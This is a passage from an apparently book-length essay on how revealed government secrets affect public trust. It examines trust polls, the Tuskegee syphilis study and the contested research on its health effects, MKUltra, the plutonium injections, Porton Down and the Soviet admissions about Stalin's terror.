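Dalton's main argument against blaming American events rests on a comparison with Canada. Canadians had no Watergate and none of America's conflicts over Vietnam and race, but they also came to trust their politicians less. In 1965 most Canadians believed that the government cared what people thought, and about two thirds now express some distrust. Trust has also fallen in most other rich democracies. Dalton concludes that explanations based on "proper nouns", such as Watergate, are mostly stories that people attach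 to the trend afterward.

He thinks a deeper cause is that people came to value autonomy more and defer less to authority as they became richer and better educated. The political scientist Joseph Nye reached a similar view in *Why People Don't Trust Government*, a 1997 book he wrote with colleagues. In *What Price a Crisis of Confidence?*, written during the fight over Bill Clinton's impeachment, Nye accepted that the lies of Johnson and Nixon had helped start the decline, but blamed its persistence on changes in culture, politics and the media. Americans had also lost confidence in universities, corporations and medicine, as he pointed out, and government deception about Vietnam is unlikely to explain those losses.

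However, slow changes in values cannot account for the timing and speed of the American fall. Dalton dates Canada's steepest decline to the 1990s in one passage and the 1980s in another, both well after America's. Generational change in attitudes to authority is also too slow to explain the American drop between October 1972 and December 1974. Nye's summary makes the decline look more sudden than it was. He wrote that confidence had dropped from three quarters in 1964 to a quarter by the early 1970s, but in Bell's series it did not reach a quarter until 1980.

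Dalton argues that a scandal or crisis starts the fall in trust, and changed expectations then keep trust from recovering. He compares this to being betrayed by a friend or spouse. His account brings the evidence together better than any single cause does, because it uses Watergate to explain when trust fell without blaming it for half a century of low readings. But it also implies that trust should stay low after a betrayal, and American trust has risen sharply more than once.

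### The recoveries, and the party in the White House

The share of Americans who trusted the government rose to 44% in the 1984 election study and 49% in two polls by CBS and the *New York Times*, in November 1985 and November 1986. It then fell to 17% in June 1994, lower than at any time during Watergate. In January 2001 it was 31%. A Gallup poll that October, less than a month after the attacks of September 11, found 60%, and the election study of October 2002 still found 55%. By 2008 it was below a third again in most polls.

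In 2001, Americans were frightened and wanted their government to protect them, and for a year or so many more of them trusted it. That recovery did not depend on the government making amends for anything. The rise under Reagan is less clear-cut because it coincided with both an economic recovery and a popular presidency.

Party loyalty also affects the answers much more than it used to. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) compares the 1970s with the present decade using a different question, which asks about trust in each branch of government. Among opponents of the president's party, trust in the executive branch fell from an average of 49% to 7%. Among supporters it rose from 75% to 87%, although Watergate probably held down the earlier figure. Trust in local government is 65%, about the same as in the 1970s, which fits poorly with the theory that Americans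 have simply stopped deferring to authority.

Polls taken since Bell's last reading, 17% in September 2025, have also found very low trust. The Daily Beast (2026) reported that 25% of people in a June Fox News poll trusted the federal government, down from 32% a year earlier. The share of Republicans who did not trust it rose from 48% to 63%, even though their party held the presidency. In October, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows for all three branches in Gallup's polling. *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever* (International Business Times, 2026) put trust in the executive branch at 33%. The previous low was 40%, which Gallup found in 1974 after Nixon resigned and in 2024 after Joe Biden performed badly in a televised debate. Two very different events led to the same figure, so a low reading alone is little evidence of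 what caused it.

Trust "never recovered" in the sense that Americans never again trusted their government as much as they did in 1964. But exposed secrets can't explain most of the gap between 1964 and today. Trust did regain the 17 points lost during Watergate, with readings of 55% and 60% in 2001 and 2002, above the 53% of October 1972. That took almost 30 years and a terrorist attack, and it didn't last. The 1964 figure may also be a poor standard for a full recovery. Pollsters first asked the question in 1958, so nobody knows whether trust of around 75% was normal or an unusual postwar high.

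## The Tuskegee syphilis study and trust in medicine

In July 1972, sixteen months after the burglary at the FBI's office in Media, the Associated Press reported that the US Public Health Service had been following hundreds of Black men with syphilis since 1932 without treating them. The men thought they were patients, whereas the FBI had never pretended to be helping the people it targeted. Polls can show that people think worse of an agency after an exposure, but in this case economists also tried to find out whether people stopped going to the doctor and whether they died sooner.

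### Forty years of false treatment

The Public Health Service recruited about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. According to Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, 399 of them had syphilis. The service wanted to record the effects of untreated syphilis. In its late stage, the disease can destroy bone, damage the aorta, and cause blindness and dementia. Doctors already knew most of this in 1932.

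Most of the men were poor and illiterate. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, recount that the service attracted them with physical examinations, hot meals and burial money. Its doctors told them they had "bad blood", and most believed they were getting some treatment for it. When the doctors wanted to perform spinal taps, which were often painful, they sent a letter saying they hoped the men had received plenty of treatment and offering a "last chance to get a second examination".

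Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis in the mid-1940s. The service withheld it from the men and discouraged them from consulting other doctors. Draft boards were screening and treating recruits for syphilis at the time, but Alsan and Wanamaker note in an earlier draft of their paper that the service ordered that the men in the study go untreated.

*Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the researchers published updates on their findings in medical journals, so any doctor could have read about the study. For the men and their families, it was a deep secret in Pozen's terms, because they had no idea that there was anything to ask about. It still counts as a secret program because the service hid the study's true purpose from the people it affected.

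Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, learned of the study in the mid-1960s. He protested to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968, comparing the study to Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. A committee at the federal Center for Disease Control decided in 1969 to continue it, according to the historian Allan Brandt's *Racism and Research* (1978). Buxtun eventually gave documents to the Associated Press, whose reporter Jean Heller broke the story. The *New York Times* ran it on July 26, 1972, under the headline "Syphilis Victims in U.S. Study Went Untreated for 40 Years" (spiked, *Tuskegee re-examined*).

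The government stopped the study that year, when 74 of the men were still alive. Brandt writes that at least 28, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of advanced syphilis. Tulane University's *Health justice remains elusive 50 years after Tuskegee Syphilis Study* lists 128 deaths from the disease or its complications, 40 wives who caught syphilis and 19 children born with it. In 1973, an official panel judged the study "ethically unjustified" and said the men should have been given penicillin. Congress passed a law on research ethics the next year. The government later paid a settlement, and it apologized in 1997.

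An institution betrays people when it invites them to rely on it for care and then uses their reliance to harm them. The Tuskegee doctors did this for 40 years. They wanted knowledge that would benefit other people, and they used the promise of care to get it. This was not paternalistic deception, because they did not believe that untreated syphilis was good for the men. This kind of betrayal could damage trust well beyond the agency responsible. The Tuskegee doctors had told the men that tests were for their own good, so a person who hears of the study has a reason to doubt any doctor who says the same.

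### A comparison in three steps

The economists Alsan and Wanamaker asked whether the news made Black men avoid doctors. Comparing the years before and after 1972 was not enough, because American medicine was changing in other ways. Southern hospitals had finished desegregating only in 1966, and public insurance for the old and the poor was expanding. As a result, Black men had been catching up in their use of medical care. The share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had seen a medical professional in the past year rose from 54% in 1963–64 to 64% in 1967–68.

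A made-up example shows how the economists dealt with this. Suppose older Black men near Tuskegee saw a doctor six times a year before 1972 and five times a year afterward, while white men in the same area went from six visits to six and a half. The Black men's visits fell by one a year, but relative to the white men's they fell by one and a half. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that changed for both, such as a new local clinic.

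But something else, such as rising unemployment, might have affected Black men across the country. Suppose Black men far from Tuskegee lost half a visit compared with white men in the same places. Subtracting that half visit from the one and a half leaves a loss of one visit specific to Black men, to the years after 1972 and to places near Tuskegee. Economists call this calculation a *triple difference*.

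Alsan and Wanamaker measured how much the gap between Black and white men widened for every thousand kilometers closer to Macon County, then repeated the comparison with Black women in place of white men. They used distance because they expected people who lived closer to identify more with the victims and so be more affected by the news. People in or near Alabama may also have heard more about the study, or considered it better evidence about their own doctors. The economists did not commit to any one of these explanations.

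They concentrated on people aged 45 to 74, for whom regular checkups and early treatment matter most. A young man with a broken leg will probably go to the hospital whatever he thinks of doctors, but a man of 55 who feels well can easily put off having his blood pressure taken.

The method gives the wrong answer if another cause also began around 1972, hurt older Black men more than white men or Black women, and hurt them more the closer they lived to Tuskegee. The method also misses any effect that was equally strong everywhere, because the last subtraction removes it.

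### Doctor visits, deaths and mistrust

The table gives Alsan and Wanamaker's estimates of how Black men's position changed after 1972 for each thousand kilometers closer to Tuskegee. The medical care figures come from a national health survey for 1969 to 1977, and the death figures come from official records for 1968 to 1987.

| Outcome | Compared with white men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
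| Doctor visits in a year | 1.9 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Chance of a hospital stay in a year | 2.5 points lower | 1.7 points lower |
| Death rate, all causes, adjusted for age | about 4% higher | about 9% higher |
| Death rate, chronic diseases | about 7% higher | about 11% higher |

The effects are large. A Black man living 680 kilometers closer to Tuskegee than another, a typical difference in the survey, made roughly one fewer visit a year, or 20 to 30% of Black men's average before the news. Black men were also less likely to enter a hospital, but they spent more nights there. Alsan and Wanamaker take this to mean they were sicker by the time they went.

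Several details fit the idea that men were avoiding doctors in particular. Black men near Tuskegee did not cut back on dentist visits, and their rate of violent death did not rise. Doctor visits fell more steeply among men with little education or income, who had more in common with the sharecroppers in the study. The economists found no such pattern in doctor visits by Black women, compared with white women, or by Black boys under ten.

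Alsan and Wanamaker estimated from the death rates that the study's exposure shortened the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. In 1980, white men of that age could expect to live 3.9 years longer than Black men, so the drop would explain about 35% of the gap. They raised the estimate to up to 1.5 years in the version published in 2018.

There is much less evidence on mistrust itself. The General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, did not include the questions about doctors that the economists needed until 1998, 26 years after Heller's report. In that year, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were more likely to distrust a doctor's judgment and to fear that doctors would deny them treatment they needed. For a typical difference in distance, the gap in distrust was 9 percentage points compared with white men and 12 compared with Black women.

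These answers cannot show that trust fell after 1972, because nobody knows what the same people would have said in 1971. The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016) said mistrust spiked once the truth came out, but the survey measured it only once. The pattern was also not very specific to Tuskegee. When Alsan and Wanamaker measured distance from other places instead, about a quarter of those places gave a stronger result for the fear of being denied treatment. However, if the most distrustful men had already died, as the economists' own theory suggests, the 1998 survey would understate the original mistrust.

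If the estimates for doctor visits are right, Tuskegee led people in one group to withdraw some of their cooperation, which the revelations about the FBI and the CIA apparently did not do. Such withdrawal is part of what defines a legitimacy crisis. The distrust also spread from the agency responsible to doctors who had nothing to do with the study. In a later article, *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman call the harm to men outside the study "peripheral trauma".

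### Objections to the estimates

Aaron Carroll, who wrote the *New York Times* article, accepted that the differences in care and deaths were real but doubted that the Tuskegee study had caused them. He found it hard to believe that Black women would not have shared the men's fears. Alsan and Wanamaker answer that most women had dealt with doctors when they gave birth and had learned that many could be trusted. In the model of beliefs in their 2017 paper, *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, people with such experience react less to bad news about the profession.

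If the model is right, Black veterans should also have reacted less, since they had met doctors in the military, and in the data they did. But veterans could also use federal veterans' hospitals, so they would have had somewhere else to go if local doctors and hospitals had begun to treat Black men worse. The comparison with veterans therefore doesn't settle whether patients were avoiding doctors or doctors were turning patients away, which was another of Carroll's worries. The comparison with Black women is better evidence that doctors weren't turning patients away, since a hospital that turned away Black men would probably have turned away Black women too.

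Carroll also pointed out that a circle around Macon County covers most of the Deep South, where Black men's health could have suffered for many reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker tested this by repeating their analysis on the South alone. The results for deaths held up and were slightly larger. The results for doctor visits were about the same size but no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

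The economists also repeated the analysis with every other state as the center of the circle. Macon County gave a stronger result for doctor visits than 92% of them, so about four states gave a result at least as strong. Places close to Alabama would naturally give similar results, but 92% is still below the 95% that researchers usually require. For deaths from chronic disease, the equivalent test gave 92% when comparing Black men with white men, and 98% when comparing Black men with Black women.

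There is also little data from before the exposure. The survey of doctor visits covers only three earlier years, and in one of them, 1969, the pattern already differed from that of 1972. The economists averaged the death records over pairs of years, which leaves only two earlier data points. With so few points, it is hard to rule out that Black men near Tuskegee were already falling behind for some other reason.

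The harshest criticism came from the economist Robert Kaestner, who reexamined the question using restricted government health data. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (Kaestner, 2024), he concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods, and that their article contains no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's death rate. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published the critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply in a later issue.

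Alsan and Wanamaker's argument depends heavily on the assumption about distance. Newspapers in New York and Chicago and magazines with mostly Black readers covered the story, so a man in Detroit could have known as much about the study as a man in Georgia. They do have some independent support for their view. When they replaced distance with the share of an area's Black migrants who had come from Alabama, they again found fewer doctor visits and more deaths. But family ties to Alabama would also correlate with other things that could affect a man's health in late middle age, such as having grown up poor in the segregated South.

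Kaestner considered it plausible that the study had caused mistrust, but he disputed the claim that it led to deaths. The national trend is the part of the finding that depends least on the disputed methods. Older Black men's death rates had been moving closer to white men's until the early 1970s, when the gap began to widen again, while Black women continued to catch up with white women. The study's exposure may have contributed to the widening gap among men. The link with distance from Tuskegee is suggestive but contested, and the figure of 1.4 or 1.5 years is weaker still, because it depends on that link and on the assumption that mistrust was the cause.

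### Surveys of people who know about the study

In a 2005 telephone survey in Baltimore, Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist tested whether people who knew about the Tuskegee study were more distrustful than those who didn't, as one might expect if its exposure had made people distrust doctors. Black respondents trusted medical care less than white respondents did, but knowing about the study made no difference. Alsan and Wanamaker dismiss the survey because other researchers severely criticized its methods.

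But a larger effort reached a similar result. The Tuskegee Legacy Project, a research team that grew out of a 1994 bioethics conference, wrote a questionnaire about medical research. According to Claudio, it measured how willing people were to take part and, with the "Guinea Pig Fear Factor Scale", how much they feared being used. Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents but about as willing to participate. In 2008, Ralph Katz and colleagues on the project reported that people who had heard of the Tuskegee study, or knew its details, were no less willing to participate than others.

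However, people often cite Tuskegee when researchers ask them to explain their mistrust. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People*, a review of cancer research that uses tissue and blood samples, lists several studies in which Black participants' mistrust was largely attributed to Tuskegee. But people don't always know why they distrust someone, and Tuskegee is a ready explanation. A Scientific American article on reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines called Tuskegee "shorthand for past medical betrayal".

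*The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also looks for an effect of distance, comparing American counties during the vaccination campaign. Counties with many Black residents started with lower vaccination rates than those with few and gradually caught up, though not completely. They caught up more slowly if they were closer to Tuskegee. In the researchers' model, the racial gap disappears about 750 miles from Tuskegee. That distance is the point at which two estimated effects cancel out, not an observed boundary.

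This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hou and colleagues mention in a note that vaccination rates were lower near Tuskegee regardless of a county's racial makeup. White residents had no obvious reason to connect the study with their own doctors, so something else about the region must have kept rates down, and it may have slowed vaccination among Black residents too. The main data are also county totals, so they cannot show which residents were getting vaccinated. A University of Georgia news release, *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, nevertheless says that Black people in Tuskegee were much slower to get vaccinated than their white neighbors.

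The surveys and the studies of distance could both be right, because they measured different things. Katz and his colleagues used answers, mostly about joining research, from adults of all ages in 1999 and 2000, more than 25 years after the exposure. Alsan and Wanamaker studied older men's decisions about whether to see a doctor in the 1970s. A man who stopped seeing doctors in 1973 might well have died before the surveys.

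People can also inherit mistrust without knowing its cause. A woman whose grandfather refused to see doctors may have learned to be wary of them without hearing why. Comparing people who know about the study with people who don't would then find no difference in trust, because both groups have inherited the same caution. Knowledge of the study is also hard to measure. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2009) deals with the difference between recalling what the study was and recognizing it when an interviewer describes it. Some people also misremember the study as worse than it was, believing that the government gave the men syphilis.

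Susan Reverby, a historian of the study, gave Carroll another explanation in an interview. She said people often use "Tuskegee" as "a metaphor for structural racism", and that this racism is the real issue. The medical historian Alice Dreger agreed that Black Americans who distrust the health system have plenty of current reasons: "They don't have to look back 40 years."

On this view, it is unsurprising that knowing the details makes no difference. A patient whose doctor ignores her pain has reason for mistrust whether or not she has heard of Macon County. If she has, the name gives her a way to describe what she already believes. Reverby's explanation could also account for the 1998 answers and the vaccination rates if doctors treated Black patients worse in and around Alabama than elsewhere. But racism in medicine was much older than the exposure, so it does not by itself explain why older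 Black men began to fall behind in the 1970s while Black women did not.

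## Cold War experiments on people without their consent

The Tuskegee doctors wanted medical knowledge. In the same decades, American officials preparing for a conflict with the Soviet Union also experimented on people without their consent. The CIA drugged strangers under a program called MKUltra, and doctors working on the atomic bomb injected hospital patients with plutonium. The CIA destroyed most of its MKUltra files before the public knew about the program, so the facts came out in fragments. The Department of Energy opened its own archives on the radiation experiments, and President Bill Clinton appointed outsiders to study them.

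### MKUltra and the missing files

In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved a proposal by Richard Helms, a senior official in its covert branch, to fund secret research on controlling human behavior. The Church Committee's account of the program, included in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), describes how specialists at universities, hospitals and drug companies looked for promising substances, which doctors then tested on volunteers. Some of these volunteers were imprisoned addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, who were rewarded with the drug they were addicted to.

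Bureau of Narcotics agents working for the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge. An agent might meet a stranger in a bar, invite him to an apartment and slip the drug into his food or drink, sometimes while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor was present, and the agents could rarely check on people after the first few hours. Some of the people drugged were ill for days, and at least one went to the hospital.

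In November 1953 Sidney Gottlieb, the CIA chemist in charge of the drug research, and a colleague tested LSD on a group of Army scientists by putting it in their after-dinner liqueur. One of them, Frank Olson, became paranoid and depressed. Nine days after the test, he fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel room in New York. The CIA made sure his family got death benefits but didn't tell them about the LSD. Dulles wrote critical letters to Gottlieb and another official, but his deputy had them told that the letters were "not reprimands". The tests on unwitting people continued until 1963, when the CIA's inspector general found out about them and recommended stopping them.

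In January 1973 Gottlieb had the MKUltra records destroyed on the orders of Helms, who was now director. The program became public in 1975 through the Rockefeller Commission and the Church Committee, which had to rely heavily on the inspector general's old report. Senator Edward Kennedy, who led a separate inquiry, said that nobody could be found who remembered the details, not even the man who had run the program.

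Two years later, a request under the Freedom of Information Act led a CIA employee to seven boxes of financial papers. A budget office had sent them to a records center in 1970, so the people who destroyed the files missed them, as did those who searched in 1975. The papers covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. Six subprojects involved tests on unwitting people, and some of another 19 may have as well. The CIA could no longer determine the purpose of three others. Stansfield Turner, the new director, told senators that the papers did not name anyone who had been drugged. The destroyed files might not have named them either, because the inspector general had noted in 1963 that the practice was to keep no records of how tests were planned and approved.

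This was a *partial exposure*, one that leaves the public unable to learn how far a program went. Turner said that the boxes mostly added detail to what the CIA had already disclosed. He may have been right, but the files had been destroyed, so he couldn't prove it. In Pozen's terms, MKUltra went from a deep secret to a shallow one. People know that something is missing, but they can't recover it through lawsuits or records requests. Kennedy complained that the facts kept trickling out month after month, and said that releasing everything was the best way for the country to move past the period.

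### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or for its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how the body absorbed and excreted it so that they could protect the workers who handled it. The 1995 *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, concluded that the doctors had not expected the injections to help the patients, and that the patients had probably not consented to being used this way. An investigator in Chicago recalled telling patients there that the injection was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help other people. The committee called this misleading because it implied that the patients might benefit.

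The doctors often chose patients who seemed likely to die before plutonium could give them cancer. But they had misdiagnosed some, and a few were still alive more than 20 years later. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, and it accepted that the results still helped protect nuclear workers. It nevertheless judged the injections unethical because the doctors had deceived sick people who trusted them. Officials continued the deception in 1973 by telling dead patients' relatives that a follow-up study concerned past medical treatment.

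Some of this was public long before it caused a scandal. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, held an internal inquiry in 1974, and a House subcommittee published a report on radiation experiments in 1986. In November 1993, Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the plutonium patients, whom earlier accounts had known only by code numbers, and described their lives. According to the Advisory Committee, the news reports of late 1993 startled most citizens, although others pointed out that doctors had published some of the experiments at the time. The Tuskegee study had also appeared in print without most of the public knowing about it.

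Hazel O'Leary, the secretary of energy, responded by opening the files instead of defending her department. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) dates her "Openness Initiative" to December 7, 1993. Nine days later, Senator John Glenn released a government report on 13 occasions when nuclear facilities deliberately released radioactivity into the environment. The public had known about only one of them, according to IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

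### An independent committee and a public archive

In January 1994 Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee, most of them experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* explains that he ordered federal agencies to give the committee any relevant document, secret or not. The committee held 16 public meetings and heard from more than 200 witnesses. It identified nearly 4,000 experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, and several hundred deliberate releases of radiation.

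Some of the committee's findings were reassuring. Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material to trace how the body works, and most of these were unlikely to have hurt the adults who took part. The government had openly promoted this kind of research. But the committee also reported that at least several hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer after the government did not require mine owners to ventilate the mines and did not adequately warn the miners. This failure was much deadlier than the plutonium experiments but had attracted less attention. The fuller disclosure helped people distinguish the harmless experiments from the harmful ones, which they still cannot do for many MKUltra subprojects.

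The public also got access to the committee's records, which went to the National Archives along with a guide for people who wanted to look up their own cases. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, an official response to the committee, reports that agencies had put nearly 300,000 pages online and declassified about 7,000 documents for the project. Its opening part, *Openness in Government*, adds that thousands of people had asked whether they had been subjects.

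Even this disclosure was incomplete. The committee found only fragmentary records of most experiments, usually without the subjects' names or doses. According to the Advisory Committee, officials had purged the files of the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence division in the 1970s and as late as 1989, and many records of what they destroyed were also missing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government took a significant portion of the collection offline. But the committee had at least told people which records were missing and where to find the rest.

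The same inquiry showed that a partial exposure can cause trouble for an agency for decades. The committee asked the CIA whether MKUltra had included radiation experiments, which the program's charter allowed. The CIA searched the remaining records, interviewed people who had been involved and concluded that it probably had not. The committee found no evidence to the contrary. But Helms had ordered the program's files destroyed 22 years earlier, so the agency could not clear itself of experiments it may never have conducted. Its own report conceded that the state of the records would probably leave questions in the public's mind.

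### What happened to trust

The committee suggested that the greatest harm from the experiments and releases might be "the legacy of distrust they created". *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, quotes the committee as saying that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. This is plausible for the families and communities who had spent years asking for answers, but the committee's own survey found little sign of a wider loss of trust in medical research.

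The Advisory Committee's staff questioned 1,882 patients at cancer and heart clinics across the country, and 95% of those they approached took part. The Committee reports that 52% had a very favorable attitude to medical research, 37% a somewhat favorable one and 5% an unfavorable one. Nine percent thought research usually or always posed unreasonable risks. Black patients were more likely than others to think so, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as education and health. They were also more likely to believe that people were pressured into taking part.

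In longer interviews with 103 patients who had been in research, many said they had joined because they trusted their doctor, and some believed a hospital would never allow a study that was bad for them. The Advisory Committee found this trust encouraging but also worrying, since these patients paid little attention to the consent forms meant to protect them. In the title of an article that drew on the interviews, Kass, Sugarman and colleagues (1996) called trust the "fragile foundation" of medical research.

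The survey was a poor test of how the disclosures affected trust. Nobody had asked the same questions before Welsome's articles, and a survey of clinic patients probably missed people who avoid doctors. More than half of the patients were over 60, and older people viewed research more favorably. The wording also mattered, since patients liked the phrase "medical study" but reacted badly to "medical experiment", which one said "almost sounds like Frankenstein". The results do show that most patients still trusted medical research when the plutonium injections had recently been in the news.

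Neither disclosure clearly affected the national trust polls. The first MKUltra revelations came in 1975, when the CIA's ratings were falling, but news about assassination plots and opened mail came out the same year, so the polls can't be used to separate their effects. General trust hardly changed that year. It reached its low point in June 1994, seven months after Welsome's articles, but the decline had begun in the late 1980s, and nothing in the poll series links it to the radiation disclosures.

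The two cases therefore can't show that full disclosure preserves trust better than partial exposure. They also differ in other ways that could affect trust. O'Leary spoke after the Cold War had ended, and she was revealing what officials of a defunct agency had done half a century earlier, so she had little to lose by being candid. Turner was answering for an agency that still employed some people from the MKUltra years and still needed secrecy to do its work. The clearer advantage of full disclosure is that it lets people check what officials say.

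### Fear of the Soviet Union and fear of publicity

The officials' fear of the Soviet Union was real. The CIA had heard that the Soviets were trying to buy the world's supply of LSD, and one officer told the Church Committee, "we were literally terrified". American officials also believed that Communist interrogators were using drugs on prisoners. If so, the CIA had good reason to find out how such drugs worked and how its own people could resist them.

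However, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence heard that this defensive aim soon became secondary. CIA documents from the early 1950s discuss extracting information from people and controlling them "whether willing or not". The tests in apartments were also a poor way to study a threat, because the agents running them weren't trained to observe the results. The threat itself turned out to be partly imaginary. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, testified that by about 1962 he and his colleagues had concluded that brainwashing worked mainly through isolation and prolonged stress, without any special drug.

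Secrecy even made it harder to protect people. The CIA did not tell the Army that a man had died after being given LSD. In two later projects, the Army interrogated 16 people after giving them the drug without their knowledge. The Army had approved one of these projects partly because it believed that LSD had no lasting effects.

In 1957 the CIA's inspector general wrote that the agency had to conceal the program's activities from enemies and also "from the American public in general", because people would object to conduct that was "unethical and illicit". In 1963 Helms rejected a proposal to test unwitting people only abroad, because earlier operations overseas had let too many foreigners learn of the CIA's role.

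In the radiation case, the officials' own papers undermine the security argument for secrecy even more directly. In December 1946 a Manhattan Project medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the plutonium patients because it revealed nothing the rules protected. The Advisory Committee found that an Atomic Energy Commission official refused two months later, warning of a "devastating lawsuit" and a "very poor effect on the public". Department of Energy records attribute a general policy, set out in April 1947, to Colonel O. G. Haywood. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes his instruction to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials later collected urine from people living downwind of bomb tests and called the work "nutritional studies".

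The need to protect nuclear workers justified research on plutonium but did not require deceiving the patients. The committee pointed out that members of the public had written to the Atomic Energy Commission to volunteer for radiation research. Officials classified the records because they expected the public to disapprove, so they can't easily claim that it would have approved.

### Porton Down

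Britain ran a similar program at Porton Down, a government center for chemical weapons research in Wiltshire, and officials could also cite a real threat. Germany had secretly developed nerve gases during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union had captured one of the factories. Porton's scientists wanted to know how much nerve gas on a soldier's skin or clothing would disable or kill him. They tested the gas on servicemen who had volunteered for a little extra pay and leave. Many later said they had thought they were helping with research on the common cold.

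On May 6, 1953, scientists dripped 200 milligrams of the nerve gas sarin onto cloth on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, and he died within the hour. Another serviceman had fallen into a coma after a larger dose the previous week, and the scientists had reduced the dose instead of stopping. The coroner held the inquest in private and attributed the death to misadventure. Police began to investigate the Porton tests only in 1999, after former volunteers complained. In 2004 the jury at a new, public inquest returned a verdict of unlawful killing.

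Any effect of that verdict on trust in the British government would be hard to detect, because the verdict came the year after the invasion of Iraq, when the country was arguing about whether ministers had exaggerated the case for war. Maddison's death does show how much surviving records can matter. Porton's scientists had written down the doses and what happened to each man, so half a century later a jury could learn how Maddison had died and what the scientists had known when they gave him the sarin. Most of the people the CIA drugged in San Francisco and New York have no file to ask for.

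## Soviet admissions about the past and the Communist Party's right to rule

Americans who read about MKUltra learned that the CIA had abused its powers, but nothing they read cast doubt on the elections that had put presidents in charge of it. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet leaders made admissions that cast doubt on their own right to rule. A *secret about a regime's title to rule* conceals how the rulers came to power or whether they are entitled to keep it, while a secret about an agency's conduct conceals only what officials did with power they held anyway. People who discover an agency's misconduct can demand that it stop, but if they discover that their rulers never had a right to power, they can refuse to obey them.

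The Communist Party had held power since 1917 without allowing competitive elections, so it justified its rule by history rather than votes. In the official account, the party understood the laws by which societies develop, and it had led the workers to power, industrialized a backward country, defeated Hitler and united many nations that had joined the Soviet Union freely. The 1977 constitution called it the "leading and guiding force of Soviet society". Because the party based its right to rule on this record, it had a strong reason to hide what it had done wrong.

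### What Khrushchev admitted in 1956

The party had already tried confessing once, in 1956. On February 25, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a closed session of a party congress that Joseph Stalin, who had died three years earlier, had ordered the torture and killing of loyal Communists. Khrushchev said the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934. Officials read the speech aloud at party meetings across the country. The US State Department released a copy that June, but the Soviet Union did not publish an official text until 1989.

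Khrushchev blamed Stalin's "cult of personality" and left out the millions of peasants who had starved after the state took over their farms. In Easton's terms, he gave people someone to blame so they would keep supporting the system. Inside the Soviet Union this mostly worked, although troops in Georgia fired on crowds defending Stalin's memory. In Hungary, where Communists had taken power under Soviet occupation, the speech encouraged critics of the government, and an uprising began in October. Soviet tanks crushed it within weeks, and the Hungarian party ruled for another 33 years.

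### The admissions of 1986 to 1990

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. He called his program of reforms *perestroika*, or restructuring, and his policy of allowing more open discussion *glasnost*.

Soviet officials failed the first great test of glasnost after reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. They waited about 36 hours before evacuating the plant's town, and said nothing to the rest of the country until the evening of April 28, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Families in Kyiv, about 100 kilometers away, marched in the May Day parade. Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account in August, but it put most of the blame on the plant's operators and too little on the reactor's design. Newspapers did not print maps of the wider contamination until 1989. Local people and listeners to foreign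 radio had known something was wrong, but could not know how much radiation they had received.

The secret about Chernobyl concerned the state's conduct, but the accident also undermined the party's claim that its command of science entitled it to lead. In 2006 Gorbachev wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. He had a motive to believe this, since many Russians blamed him for the collapse.

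Soviet leaders and officials admitted the extent of Stalin's terror in stages. In November 1987 Gorbachev spoke of "many thousands" of victims. Officials later canceled school history examinations because the textbooks were no longer credible. In February 1990 the KGB, the security police, reported that courts and police panels had sentenced 786,098 people to death for crimes against the state between 1930 and 1953. Survivors and bereaved families had always known that the terror happened, and some people had read Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's banned history of the camps, but almost no one outside the archives knew the terror's scale.

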